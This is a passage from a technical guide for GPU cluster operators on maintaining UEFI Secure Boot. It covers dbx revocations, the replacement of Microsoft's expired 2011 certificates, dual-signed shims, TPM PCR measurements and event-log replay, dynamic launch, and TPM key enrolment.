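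6. **Raise the SBAT minimum** in the same stages, once no image in use falls below it.
7. **Confirm each node.** An update that fwupd installs takes effect only at the next restart, so a node in the middle of a two-month training run may have the new list but still be running what an old bootloader started. After the restart, read dbx and check for the required hashes. On a test node, also confirm that the firmware refuses a revoked shim.

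Testing matters because a revocation is hard to undo. dbx is in the firmware's storage, so reinstalling the operating system doesn't change it. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* warns that nobody can reverse the BlackLotus revocations on a machine that keeps using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk. An operator with its own KEK can correct a mistaken revocation more easily, by signing a complete replacement for dbx with a later timestamp.

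Restoring the factory keys may bring back the dbx that came with the firmware, and a replacement motherboard comes with the dbx its maker installed. Either can leave a repaired node accepting bootloaders that the rest of the cluster rejects. The repair procedure should therefore also include the check in step 7, before the node rejoins the cluster.

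## Replacing the Microsoft certificates that expired in 2026

Revocation lists and new shims both depend on Microsoft's signatures, and three of the certificates behind those signatures expired in 2026. Microsoft issued them in 2011 and has published four replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Store | What it signs | Expired | 2023 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | KEK | Updates to db and dbx | 24 June 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
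| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011 | db | Shims and other third-party boot programs | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 |
| The same certificate | db | Option ROMs | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | db | The Windows bootloader | 19 October 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

A Linux shim needs Microsoft UEFI CA 2023, which is easy to confuse with Windows UEFI CA 2023, a certificate that covers only Microsoft's own bootloader. Hendricks, in *Rocky Linux and the changing Secure Boot landscape*, mistakenly says that new shims will need the Windows certificate.

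### What expiry changes

A node that booted before these dates should still boot after them. Steve McIntyre (2026), who works on Secure Boot for Debian and reviews shims, explains in *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* that under the UEFI standard, firmware should check the signature and ignore the certificate's dates, so only faulty firmware would refuse to boot the node. After the June dates passed, Lukoshko confirmed in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired* that existing systems running AlmaLinux, a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, still booted.

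In *Secure Boot CA 2023 Guide for Azure Local and Windows Server*, Lenovo's Vivas Thomas, Cudak and colleagues (2026) told customers that Microsoft would revoke the 2011 certificates after a grace period ending in October. Microsoft's notice gives October only as the month when the Windows certificate expires, and it announces no revocation. Operators can check whether the certificates are revoked on a particular node by reading its dbx, as the Lenovo engineers recommend.

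Microsoft can no longer sign new files with the expired certificates, so new shims and option ROMs will be signed only with the 2023 certificates. A node also needs the new KEK to accept new dbx updates. Without it, the node will miss revocations of any vulnerable bootloaders found from now on.

A node may have only half of the update. If it has the new db certificate but the old KEK, it can start new shims but can't receive new revocations. If it has only the new KEK, it can receive new revocations but can't start new shims. AlmaLinux's wiki treats the db certificate as more urgent, because a node without it will eventually be unable to boot current software.

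### Why the old third-party certificate stays in db

Many cards in working servers have option ROMs signed only under the 2011 certificate. According to Red Hat, hardware makers therefore have no plans to remove or revoke it in the near future. Red Hat and AlmaLinux both tell users to leave it in place. Adding it to dbx would do the most damage, because that would block the old option ROMs and any shim that has both the old and new signatures.

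The cost is that old vulnerable bootloaders, like the shims that ESET found, also stay trusted until dbx or SBAT blocks them.

McIntyre reports that some new servers already ship with only the 2023 certificates, so they reject the old vulnerable shims and also old rescue images. A cluster of identical nodes could get the same protection by deleting the 2011 certificate from db once every card has firmware with a 2023 signature. This goes against current vendor advice, so it is safer to try it on a spare node first.

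### Network cards that already need the new certificate

In a GPU cluster, the first failure may come from a network card. NVIDIA (2026) announced in the release notes for its ConnectX-7 cards that firmware version 28.39.5124 would be the last with a 2011 signature, and that from February 2026 it would sign all releases only with the 2023 authority. NVIDIA (2025) had given the same notice for ConnectX-8. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* later specified that servers need Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 when administrators update ConnectX or BlueField devices.

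Pratishtha had advised hardware companies to keep shipping files with the old signature until most machines had the new certificates, but NVIDIA stopped months before it had to. If an operator updates an NVIDIA card before the server trusts the new certificate, the card's option ROM won't load, and a node that boots through that card may not find the boot server.

The usual checks can miss a node that lacks the new option ROM certificate. Vivas Thomas and colleagues consider a server ready when it has the new KEK and two of the new db certificates, neither of which is the option ROM certificate. Lenovo added that certificate to its firmware later than the others and planned to finish in June 2026. A Lenovo node could therefore pass Lenovo's own test and still reject an updated ConnectX card.

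Conversely, an old spare card may fail in a new server that trusts only the 2023 certificates, so the card's firmware needs updating first.

### Shims with two signatures

McIntyre cites a common rule to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which in this case was late 2018. Microsoft generated the new keys in 2023 and began signing shims with them in October 2025, leaving Linux vendors eight months before the old certificate expired.

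During those months, Microsoft returned two copies of each approved shim, one signed with each certificate. It declined to put both signatures on one file because of concerns about testing. Linux vendors did this themselves by copying the signatures from both files onto a single shim. Since one match in db is enough, the result starts on old and new machines:

| Certificates in the node's db | Shim with 2011 signature only | Shim with both | Shim with 2023 signature only |
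|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 only | Starts | Starts | Blocked |
| 2011 and 2023 | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| 2023 only | Blocked | Starts | Starts |

According to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026*, dual-signed shims were available for all supported releases of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 on x86 by 10 June. AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux took the same approach. Debian had a dual-signed shim in its development version and was preparing others for its stable releases. Smaller vendors may not have obtained one. McIntyre wrote in May that the shim reviewers had expected a rush of submissions before the deadline and were surprised not to see it.

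Dual-signed shims call for caution because the NSA found earlier that most firmware reads only one signature per file. McIntyre reports that tests of a dual-signed Fedora shim showed no problems. Red Hat chose dual signing after its own testing, but Debian still expects some faulty firmware to reject such shims. In Red Hat's published example, the 2011 signature comes first, so new nodes that trust only the 2023 certificate are the most important to test.

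The next shim can't carry both the old and new signatures. A node that still lacks the 2023 certificate when that shim comes out will have to stay on a shim with known bugs or run with Secure Boot off. Red Hat's `sbchooser` tool is meant to prevent the installation of an incompatible shim, and Debian's package makes a similar check. Neither helps much with network boot, because the shim is on the boot server and the relevant certificates are in the nodes.

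### Arm nodes, including NVIDIA Grace

AlmaLinux's and Red Hat's shims for Arm processors have only the 2023 signature. Red Hat never had an Arm shim signed with the older certificate because it did not support Secure Boot on Arm before versions 9.7 and 10.0. Lukoshko points out that an Arm node that already boots one of these shims with Secure Boot on must already trust the new certificate.

This applies to nodes with NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processor if they run either distribution with factory keys. It is harder to establish whether their firmware includes Microsoft UEFI CA 2023. Arm's *SystemReady Certificate of Compliance* (2025) records that NVIDIA's GB200 reference system ran Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5, Ubuntu 24.04.2 and other standard systems, but not which Microsoft certificates it held. The Red Hat result doesn't show whether the certificate was present, because version 9.5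 predates Red Hat's support for Secure Boot on Arm. The operator has to read db on a Grace node before choosing an image. If the certificate is missing, these shims won't start, and there is no dual-signed version to use instead.

### Why Microsoft can't update the KEK alone

Microsoft can sign one db update for almost every machine, because almost every machine has Microsoft's 2011 KEK. A KEK update needs the PK owner's signature, so each server maker has to sign Microsoft's new KEK. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) warned a year ahead that the transition might depend on firmware updates that some vendors would never issue.

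According to AlmaLinux's wiki, one of the KEK updates Microsoft publishes is signed with Microsoft's own PK, so a server with Dell's or Lenovo's PK will reject it. `mokutil --pk` shows whose PK a node has.

Debian notes that the expiry doesn't affect machines that use only their owners' keys. Operators who use the combination recommended earlier, their own keys plus Microsoft's option ROM certificate, need only check that each card's firmware has a signature that matches the certificate.

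### Updating a mixed fleet

Operators of Linux clusters have to start this update themselves. Even Windows servers don't get it through the gradual automatic rollout that PCs do, according to Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026). The following order suits nodes with factory keys:

1. Read the Secure Boot state, PK, KEK and db on every node, and group the nodes by model, firmware version and certificates. Search for full certificate names. AlmaLinux's suggested search for `UEFI CA 2023` also matches the Windows and option ROM certificates, so it can pass a node that lacks the one its shim needs.

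2. Update the server firmware. Microsoft recommends doing this before adding certificates, because some older firmware handles the change badly. These are the earliest suitable versions for several GPU systems, from Dell's *PowerEdge* update guidelines, the Lenovo guide and Supermicro:

| Server or motherboard | Firmware version |
|---|---|
| Dell XE9680 | 2.8.2 |
| Lenovo SR675 V3 | QGE132T-6.10 |
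| Lenovo SR680a V3 and SR780a V3 | R3E106G-2.10 |
| Lenovo SR685a V3 | R5E114J-3.10 |
| Supermicro X13DEG-OAD | 3.0 |

3. Read db again. On Lenovo servers, the firmware update may put the new certificates only in dbDefault, the copy that the firmware uses when someone restores factory keys. A Microsoft employee explained in the comments on Pratishtha's post that Microsoft had asked makers to leave the active db to the operating system, since changing it alters PCR 7. Lenovo's remedy is to restore the factory keys, but this erases any keys the operator has added. Appending the missing certificates, as in the next step, avoids that.

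4. Add the db certificates and then the KEK with `fwupdmgr refresh` and `fwupdmgr update`. Support for this arrived in fwupd 2.0.8, though Debian found that version insufficient and recommends 2.0.20. AlmaLinux 8 has version 1.7.8, which may appear to succeed while doing nothing. Work through the cluster in the same stages as for a dbx update, with the same preparations for the change to PCR 7.

5. Reboot and confirm that all the intended certificates are present, including the one for option ROMs. Only then update the network cards.

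6. Check every shim on the boot server, in rescue images and on installation media with `pesign -S -i <file>`. The signer name "Microsoft Windows UEFI Driver Publisher" indicates the 2011 certificate. Boot each image on one node from every group in step 1.

On nodes without internet access, an administrator can use `efivar` to append the signed update files from Microsoft's `secureboot_objects` repository to db. The option ROM certificate has its own file. Debian's instructions give the attribute value as `0x67`, but the `efivar` versions in AlmaLinux 8 and 9 silently read this as zero, so AlmaLinux's instructions use the decimal form, 103. If the firmware refuses the update, the operator should not force it. HP and Fujitsu block separate db updates on some machines because earlier ones caused boot failures, and those machines need new firmware first.

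Each virtual machine has its own db, so it needs its own update. On a Linux host using KVM, updating the `edk2-ovmf` package gives the new certificates only to machines created afterwards. Existing machines can get them by running fwupd or by having their stored firmware settings reset, but a reset deletes any MOKs and the boot order. Google Cloud has included the new certificates in instances created since 7 November 2025, according to AlmaLinux's wiki, while on AWS they depend on the image that the customer registered. Updating the guests does not update the host. Broadcom's *Secure Boot Certificate Expirations* explains that a VMware host checks its own bootloader against the physical server's db.

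### Servers that will not get an update

Dell isn't updating its 12th- and 13th-generation servers, which are past the end of service. They will keep booting, and a dual-signed shim will run on them. The operator can try adding the db certificates on one of them, since that update needs only the old Microsoft KEK. However, the operator can't add the new KEK under Dell's PK without Dell's signature.

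Replacing Dell's PK with the operator's own solves this and is probably worth the work for a large group of old nodes. For a handful of nodes, it makes more sense to leave Secure Boot on with the last dual-signed shim, keep model weights off those nodes and retire them early. Debian and Microsoft both advise against responding to the missing certificates by turning Secure Boot off.

### Problems during the rollout

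The reported failures have come from installing the new certificates, not from the old ones expiring, and most have affected PCs. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reported that HP firmware from April had caused boot failures and repeated requests for disk recovery keys on business laptops and workstations. HP released corrected firmware. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft pauses Secure Boot certificate updates on some Windows 11 PCs* reported that Microsoft paused the rollout on some models in July after finding firmware faults.

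Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates*, revised in July 2026, describes an error on Hyper-V and Azure virtual machines that requires a fix on both the host and the guest. Red Hat's *How to use fwupd to enroll the Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 certificate* lists errors about missing library functions that can stop fwupd, the update tool on Linux, from running after an upgrade.

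Resetting the firmware can also undo a successful update. Microsoft warns that turning Secure Boot off and on may erase the new certificates. A commenter on a Microsoft community page said that Windows machines won't boot if the reset removes the certificate for their installed bootloader. The same would happen to a Linux node whose shim is signed only under the 2023 certificate. Technicians often restore factory keys when a node won't start, so they should first check that dbDefault contains the new certificates.

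## Measuring the boot and reading the event log

Installing a new certificate or dbx list changes the PCR values in the TPM at the next boot, and so does replacing the bootloader with a hostile one. To tell the two apart, whoever verifies the values has to know which program writes to each PCR and how to read the event log that records those writes.

### What each PCR records

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) reserves PCRs 0 to 7 for firmware and leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system. Linux has no binding standard for using PCRs 8 to 15, but the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how common programs use them. PCRs 17 to 22 are for dynamic launch, which starts a new chain of measurements after the firmware has run.

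| PCR | What it records | Written by | Routine change that alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server maker's firmware code and its version | Firmware, or startup code that runs before it | Server firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware settings, boot order, microcode, hardware details | Firmware; systemd-stub | Changed setting or boot order, new processor or memory |
| 2 | Option ROMs and other drivers from add-in cards | Firmware | Card firmware update, or a card moved to another slot |
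| 3 | Settings of those drivers | Firmware and the drivers | New RAID layout |
| 4 | Boot programs (shim, GRUB, a UKI) and attempts to start them | Firmware; shim | New bootloader or UKI |
| 5 | Partition table, bootloader settings, handover to the operating system | Firmware; systemd-boot | Repartitioned disk |
| 6 | Whatever the server maker chooses | Firmware | Depends on the maker |
| 7 | Secure Boot state, PK, KEK, db, dbx, and the certificates that approved boot files | Firmware; shim | Update to db, dbx or KEK |
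| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line | GRUB | Edited GRUB configuration |
| 9 | Files GRUB reads, and initial file systems | GRUB; the kernel | New kernel or initial file system |
| 10 | Files that the running system opens or runs | IMA, in the kernel | Almost any activity |
| 11 | Parts of the UKI, then the phases of the boot | systemd-stub, then systemd | New UKI |
| 12 | Command lines, credentials and add-ons from outside the UKI | systemd-boot; systemd-stub | New kernel option or credential |
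| 13 | Extension images for the initial file system | systemd-stub | New extension image |
| 14 | MOKs | Shim | Adding or deleting a MOK |
| 15 | Machine ID, root file system, disk encryption key | systemd | Reinstallation; differs between nodes |
| 17 | The launch module and the launch policy | Processor and launch module | New module or policy |
| 18 | The launched system's startup code, or the keys that approved it | Launch module | New startup code or key |
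| 19 | The launched operating system and its configuration | The startup code | New operating system image |
| 20–22 | Left to the launched operating system | The launched operating system | Depends on the system |

In many UKIs, systemd-stub starts the kernel. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a kernel feature that measures files as the system uses them. The table omits PCRs 16 and 23 because ordinary software can reset them, so they are not evidence of how a machine booted. Some older guides list the PCRs differently. For example, the BIOS-era table in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* assigns PCR 7 to the manufacturer instead of to Secure Boot.

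The Dell log in NVIDIA's NICo manual comes from a machine that booted `scout.efi`, the image containing the scout agent. PCR 1 has the boot order and individual boot entries, and PCR 2 has the 29 drivers. PCR 7 has the four key stores, an entry showing that Secure Boot was off, and another showing that the machine had no protection against devices that read or write memory directly. PCR 11 has the kernel, initial file system, command line and three smaller parts of the UKI.

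Other PCRs don't match the registry. PCR 8 contains the name `scout.efi` instead of GRUB's commands, and PCR 10 contains the single letter "s" instead of IMA's measurements. A verifier therefore can't assume that a PCR above 7 contains the same kind of measurement on every node.

PCR 4 includes measurements of a Dell program, `System_Services.efi`, as well as `scout.efi`. The Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to ignore programs that run and return control before the real boot starts. Such a program can add later entries that make it seem as if it never ran. The verifier therefore needs a reference value for Dell's program too.

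PCRs 3 and 6 contain only a separator, a fixed value that the firmware adds to each of PCRs 0 to 7 just before starting the first boot program. With SHA-256, a register containing only the usual separator has the value `3d458cfe…` on every machine, so checking it proves almost nothing. NVIDIA's example command for automatically approving all machines builds the reference values from PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. NVIDIA warns that automatic approval accepts anything. Even after an administrator turned it off, a node with an altered image would still match those reference values, because on the Dell machine none of the four registers contains a measurement of `scout.efi`.

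### Inside a log entry

Each entry has a PCR index, an event type, one or more digests and some event data. This is the separator in PCR 3, with the digest shortened:

```
PCR index:   3
Event type:  EV_SEPARATOR
Digests:     sha256: df3f6198...
Event data:  00000000
```

Only the digest goes to the TPM. A TPM can keep a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash function, and each log entry then has one digest per bank. Many servers use SHA-256, while NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches use SHA-384, according to NVIDIA's *TPM*. On Linux, the command `tpm2_eventlog /sys/kernel/security/tpm0/binary_bios_measurements` prints the log in readable form.

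Entries of type EV_NO_ACTION never reach the TPM. The first entry in every log is one of these and identifies the log's format. A verifier has to skip them when it recomputes the PCRs, and it shouldn't trust their contents without other evidence, since no PCR protects them.

On some machines, the TPM is initialised by code that runs before the firmware, and PCR 0 then starts at 3 or 4 instead of zero. An EV_NO_ACTION entry in the event log contains the starting value. A verifier that always starts PCR 0 from zero will reject these machines even though nothing is wrong with them.

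The firmware can add entries after the operating system has copied the log. It also puts these late entries in a second table, so the program that assembles the log has to include them without counting any twice.

### A replay by hand

To replay a log, a verifier starts each register at its initial value and applies the extend rule to one digest after another. A SHA-256 value has 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses three-digit numbers and a toy rule in place of the hash: multiply the old value by 7, add the digest, and keep the last three digits. (The toy rule is easy to reverse and SHA-256 isn't, but the replay works the same way.) The entries are a simplified PCR 4 from a machine that boots `scout.efi`:

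| Log entry | Digest | Calculation | PCR 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware tries a boot option | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Separator | 223 | 7 × 412 + 223 = 3,107 | 107 |
| `scout.efi` | 568 | 7 × 107 + 568 = 1,317 | 317 |

If the quote also contains 317, the log matches the TPM. The verifier then checks that 568 is the reference value for `scout.efi`.

Suppose an intruder replaces `scout.efi` with a version whose digest is 935. The firmware measures the file before starting it, so the register ends at 684 (7 × 107 + 935 = 1,684). The node fails whether or not the intruder edits the log. If the log is unchanged, the replay gives 684 and matches the quote, but 935 is not a reference value. If the intruder changes 935 to 568 in the log, every digest matches a reference value, but the replay gives 317 and the quote contains 684.

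Swapping the first two entries gives 379 instead of 317, even though the digests are the same. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires firmware to record measurements in the same order at every boot, but moving a network card to another slot can change the order in PCR 2.

### What the hashes leave unprotected

The readable part of an entry may have no connection to its digest. The Trusted Computing Group's specification and systemd's documentation define what each digest covers:

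| Entry | Event data | What the digest covers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot variable, such as dbx | Its name and full contents | The event data |
| Boot program or driver | Its location and load address | The program itself |
| Contents of a UKI section | The section's name | The contents |
| Command line from outside the UKI | The command line | The command line |

The verifier can check the log entry for a Secure Boot variable by hashing the event data and comparing the result with the digest. It can check the command line the same way, but must leave out any trailing zero bytes in entries from systemd. However, an intruder with root can rewrite the description of a boot program or UKI section without affecting the replay.

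This is dangerous if a policy relies on descriptions. For example, if the verifier ignores every program whose path points to Dell's diagnostics, an intruder can put that path beside the digest of a malicious bootloader. The verifier should match entries by digest and require an explanation for every digest in the registers it checks.

That can be laborious for firmware. The documentation for Dasharo, 3mdeb's firmware, warns that the log alone is rarely enough to tell what the firmware measured, because the format is limited. Older entries for blocks of firmware contain only an address and a length. The 2023 specification adds a description field, which makes the log easier to read, but the description is no better protected than the address and length.

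A matching replay also can't rule out that an unmeasured component ran. A bootloader may start a program without measuring it, or a driver may load extra code without using the firmware's loading function.

The verifier can require certain entries, such as one for each part of the UKI, and reject a log that lacks them. This detects when a known component is no longer measured, but it doesn't detect an unmeasured component that isn't on the verifier's list. Some gaps are legitimate. Firmware doesn't have to record a driver that Secure Boot blocked, and if someone updates a card's firmware while the node is running, PCR 2 still reflects the old version until the next boot.

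### How updates change PCR 7

The firmware measures the SecureBoot setting, PK, KEK, db and dbx into PCR 7. It then adds the db entry that approved each driver or boot program, and shim adds most of its own certificates and its SBAT data. An update therefore changes specific entries:

| Update | Entries in PCR 7 that change | Other PCRs |
|---|---|---|
| New dbx list | dbx | None |
| New Microsoft certificates in db | db | None |
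| New Microsoft KEK | KEK | None |
| Shim signed only under the 2023 certificate | The db entry that approved shim | 4 |
| Network card firmware signed under a different certificate | The db entry that approved the option ROM | 2 |
| Higher SBAT minimum | Shim's SBAT data | None |
| Secure Boot turned off | SecureBoot, and the entries for approved files disappear | None |

When a running node installs a dbx update, PCR 7 stays the same until the node restarts, because the firmware measured the old list during boot. At the next boot, the digests of SecureBoot, PK, KEK and db are the same as before, but dbx has a new one, so the final value of PCR 7 changes.

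A verifier that compares only final PCR values can't distinguish a dbx update from an attack. With the event log, it can confirm that only the dbx entry changed. It can also read the new dbx, because the event data contains the whole list and the digest protects it. It can then check that the list includes the hashes the operator requires, regardless of where the other entries came from. Since two up-to-date nodes can have different dbx lists, checking for required hashes should be easier to maintain than a separate approved PCR 7 value for every variant.

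Replacing the 2011 certificates can change PCR 7 three times, once each for the db update, the KEK update and a new shim. Installing the db and KEK updates before the same restart avoids one of these changes. When a shim is dual-signed and a node trusts both certificates, the firmware records whichever db entry it used, so two server models with identical key stores may record different entries.

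PCR 7 mostly identifies signers rather than files, so an attacker who boots an old kernel with a valid signature may leave PCR 7 unchanged. For the switch trays covered by NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), NVIDIA supplies reference values only for PCRs 0 and 7. A verifier can use these to check the firmware and the Secure Boot policy, but not which version of shim, GRUB or the kernel ran, because those are measured into PCR 4.

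### Testing what a boot measures

To check which measurements a boot actually makes, Lacko and Švenda watched the TPM from outside the machine. A virtual machine normally exchanges commands with its software TPM through a socket. Their tool, TPMSpy, takes the TPM's place on that socket, records each command and forwards it to the TPM. The software in the virtual machine needs no changes, and a compromised kernel inside it can't alter the recording.

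They tested every major version of systemd from 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, on the Linux distribution NixOS. They booted each version 1,000 times to look for measurements that changed value or order by chance, and reported none. They also recorded Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11.

The firmware's log agreed with the recordings of the early boot, so it was accurate for the events it covered. The documentation was less reliable. systemd's bootloader had measured the kernel command line into PCR 8 since version 230 in 2016, but nobody documented this until version 248 in 2021. Version 251 moved the measurement to PCR 12 to avoid a conflict with GRUB. A verifier that expected the command line in PCR 8 would have failed after that update, even if the command line had not changed.

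A kernel update can have a similar effect. Linux began measuring the initial file system into PCR 9 in version 5.17. NixOS was still using 5.15 when it adopted systemd 251, so those measurements appeared only after it moved to kernel 6.1.

On Fedora 43 with a UKI, Lacko and Švenda did not find the expected command line measurement in PCR 12. This may be intended because, according to systemd's documentation, a command line built into the UKI is measured into PCR 11 with the other parts, and only one supplied from outside needs a separate measurement. In the same test, an expected file system measurement was missing from PCR 15, and the disk encryption key appeared there only after they added a kernel option. An operator who tied a policy to PCR 15 without checking it might be relying on a measurement that is never made.

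Their most important finding for verifiers is that the firmware's log is incomplete for PCRs 10, 11 and 15. IMA and systemd keep their own logs:

| Log | Location on a Linux node | PCRs |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware log | `/sys/kernel/security/tpm0/binary_bios_measurements` | 0–9 and 11–14, up to the start of the kernel |
| systemd log | `/run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log` | Later entries in 11, all entries in 15, and sometimes others |
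| IMA log | `/sys/kernel/security/ima/binary_runtime_measurements` | 10 |

A node's agent has to send every log that covers a register in the verifier's policy. For PCR 11, the verifier replays the firmware's entries first, then systemd's. Before version 255, systemd wrote its entries only to the system journal, so an older node image may need a different agent.

The value of PCR 11 also depends on when the node makes the quote, because systemd extends the register with words such as "enter-initrd", "sysinit" and "ready" as the boot reaches each phase. A quote made before "ready" will therefore differ from one made after it, though both are correct. Operators who compare final values should request the quote at the same phase each time.

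A newer systemd service creates a similar problem for the firmware's registers. According to the UAPI Group, it adds the text "os-separator" to PCRs 0 to 7 and several others when Linux first gets access to the TPM, which protects machines whose firmware doesn't add its own separator. However, the Trusted Computing Group says the operating system should never use PCRs 0 to 7. If an image update adds the service, all eight firmware registers change even though the firmware is the same, and NICo would need new reference values because it compares PCR values.

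systemd has also started creating extra registers in the TPM's permanent storage, because the ordinary ones are nearly all in use. One of them records the root hash of each dm-verity image, which would identify a GPU node's root image. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete such a register and create it again, so systemd records its identity in PCR 9 and allows the first write only from the initial file system. An ordinary quote doesn't include these registers, and a verifier needs a different TPM command to get signed values.

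TPMSpy would be useful in an image build system, where it could show whether a new image measures everything the verifier expects. It can't show what a physical server's firmware measures, because the virtual machine has different firmware. Lacko and Švenda recorded PCRs 0 to 7 but didn't interpret them, because they knew of no precise documentation for what the firmware should measure. Their method also misses any component that never contacts the TPM.

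### Starting again after the firmware

All the measurements in PCRs 0 to 15 depend on code that runs from power-on, an arrangement called a static root of trust. On the Dell machine, that code includes several blocks of firmware and the 29 drivers. In a dynamic launch, a special processor instruction starts a new chain of measurements with a much smaller piece of code, and the result doesn't depend on the earlier firmware having measured itself correctly.

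Intel calls its version Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), and the instruction is GETSEC. A launch has four steps:

1. The bootloader puts the kernel and a small module signed by Intel in memory, then runs GETSEC.
2. The processor stops its other cores, protects the module's memory from devices and checks Intel's signature.
3. The TPM resets PCRs 17 to 22 to zero, and the processor measures the module into PCR 17. Ordinary software can't trigger this reset.
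4. The module checks the machine's configuration, measures the startup code of the new system, and runs it.

AMD's SKINIT instruction runs a loader of up to 64 KB. The processor protects the loader's memory, resets the same PCRs and has the TPM measure the loader into PCR 17 before starting it. SKINIT itself doesn't require a signature from AMD, so the verifier has to recognise the loader's hash.

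After power-on, PCRs 17 to 22 contain only ones. A quote with that value means no dynamic launch has happened since the last restart. If a hostile bootloader launches a different kernel, the new measurements reveal the change, even if the bootloader forged entries in the earlier registers.

The exact use of PCRs 18 and 19 varies. OpenXT's *TPM PCRS Values*, from an open-source project for isolating virtual machines, assigns PCR 18 to the startup code and PCR 19 to the operating system. The guide to Intel's attestation software also lists the hash of the key that signed the launch module under PCR 18. For Linux hosts, the guide lists a machine-specific identifier under PCR 19, so the operator can't use one PCR 19 value for the whole cluster.

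### Firmware that keeps running

A dynamic launch can't remove all the earlier firmware. During boot, the firmware installs code for system management mode (SMM), a processor mode that interrupts the operating system to handle tasks such as power management. This code can normally access all the machine's memory, and the kernel can't monitor it.

In 2009 Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska of the security company Invisible Things Lab defeated TXT by compromising the SMM code before the launch. TXT measured a genuine hypervisor, which the SMM code then altered without changing the PCRs. Later in 2009 and in 2011, the company found flaws in Intel's signed launch module. Intel released corrected modules, but the old ones still have valid signatures, so the machine or the verifier has to reject them.

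Intel's newer processors can restrict which memory SMM code may access, and they report those restrictions for the launched kernel to check. Smith (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86*, discussing proposed Linux support, was more concerned with adding this check than with the other remaining firmware code. Without the check, the verifier still has to trust the server maker's SMM code.

The other remaining code is UEFI's runtime services, functions that the kernel calls to change firmware variables such as dbx. The kernel developer Biesheuvel (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86*, tried the proposed support on an old HP laptop and was surprised that these services still worked after a launch. This meant that firmware code the launch was supposed to exclude was still running with the kernel's privileges, and Biesheuvel asked whether this defeated the launch's purpose. Smith agreed that it should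 be possible to measure that code. An operator can also disable the services with the kernel option `efi=noruntime`, but Linux then can't install dbx or certificate updates.

### Linux support and who uses it

Linux already supports TXT through tboot, a small program that performs the launch before the kernel starts, but tboot works only on Intel processors. The TrenchBoot project is trying to build support for several vendors' processors into the kernel, after tboot's developers declined to accept code for other vendors.

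Progress has been slow. The kernel patches were in their seventh version in early 2024, according to Phoronix's *TrenchBoot Progress For Adding More Security & Integrity To The Boot Process* (2024). Philipson (2026), in *[PATCH v16 00/38] x86*, submitted the sixteenth version on 15 May 2026, still as a proposal for inclusion in Linux. It adds about 6,400 lines and covers only Intel. AMD support has to wait until the shared code is settled, and Arm developers also hope to build on that code.

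A dispute over the design caused some of the delay. Biesheuvel argued that the design tied the kernel's boot interface too closely to TXT and would be a burden to maintain, and he wrote an alternative in which the bootloader handles more of the launch. The May version adopts parts of that alternative and includes three of his patches, so the objection seems to have been at least partly resolved.

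The known users are mostly projects with unusually strict security requirements. OpenXT uses tboot and has proposed moving to TrenchBoot, partly because tboot has problems with access to the event log and UEFI. Qubes OS, a desktop system that isolates programs in virtual machines, uses TrenchBoot to detect tampering with a computer left unattended. VMware's server hypervisor also supports TXT.

There is little evidence that large operators use this method. IBM announced in 2014 that its SoftLayer cloud would offer TXT on rented physical servers. Phoronix's *Oracle Sends Out Latest Linux Patches So Trenchboot Can Securely Launch* reported that Oracle's engineers had written an early version of the TrenchBoot patches. This suggests that Oracle, which has a large cloud, is interested, but it doesn't establish that Oracle's servers use the patches. No operator of a large GPU cluster is publicly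 known to start its nodes this way.

For most clusters, it makes sense to wait before adopting dynamic launch. AMD nodes would need a kernel with patches that Linux hasn't accepted. On Intel nodes, tboot is another program to maintain, and the operator still has to trust SMM code. An operator whose verifier still compares only final PCR values would probably gain more from having it read the event logs.

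## Proving which machine is answering

A verifier that replays an event log correctly may still not know which server produced it, because nodes of the same model that boot the same image can have the same PCR values. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that PCR 0, for example, isn't unique enough to provide a strong link. A compromised node could therefore answer with a healthy node's quote unless the verifier knows which TPM belongs to each server and which key that TPM signs with.

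### Two keys in the TPM

Every TPM has an endorsement key (EK), a key pair whose private half never leaves the TPM. The TPM's maker normally issues a certificate for the public half, which lets a verifier confirm that the TPM is genuine. The TPM derives the EK from a secret seed, so the key usually stays the same after someone clears the TPM.

The TPM signs quotes with a second key, the attestation key (AK), which it creates on request. An AK is restricted, meaning that the TPM won't use it to sign a quote forged by software.

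The EK normally can't sign quotes because it is a decryption key. *What Attestation is*, a tutorial on TPMs, notes that the TPM specifications require only a decryption EK. Some TPMs also have a signing EK, which can certify an AK directly. Privacy is one reason for keeping the EK and AK separate. An EK identifies a chip for life, so anyone who collected quotes signed with it could link them to one machine. An owner can instead use a different AK for each service. A cluster operator doesn't need to hide its nodes from its own verifier, but its TPMs follow the same design.

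### Enrolling a node

Since the EK can only decrypt, the verifier tests it with an encrypted challenge:

1. The node sends its EK certificate and the public half of its AK.
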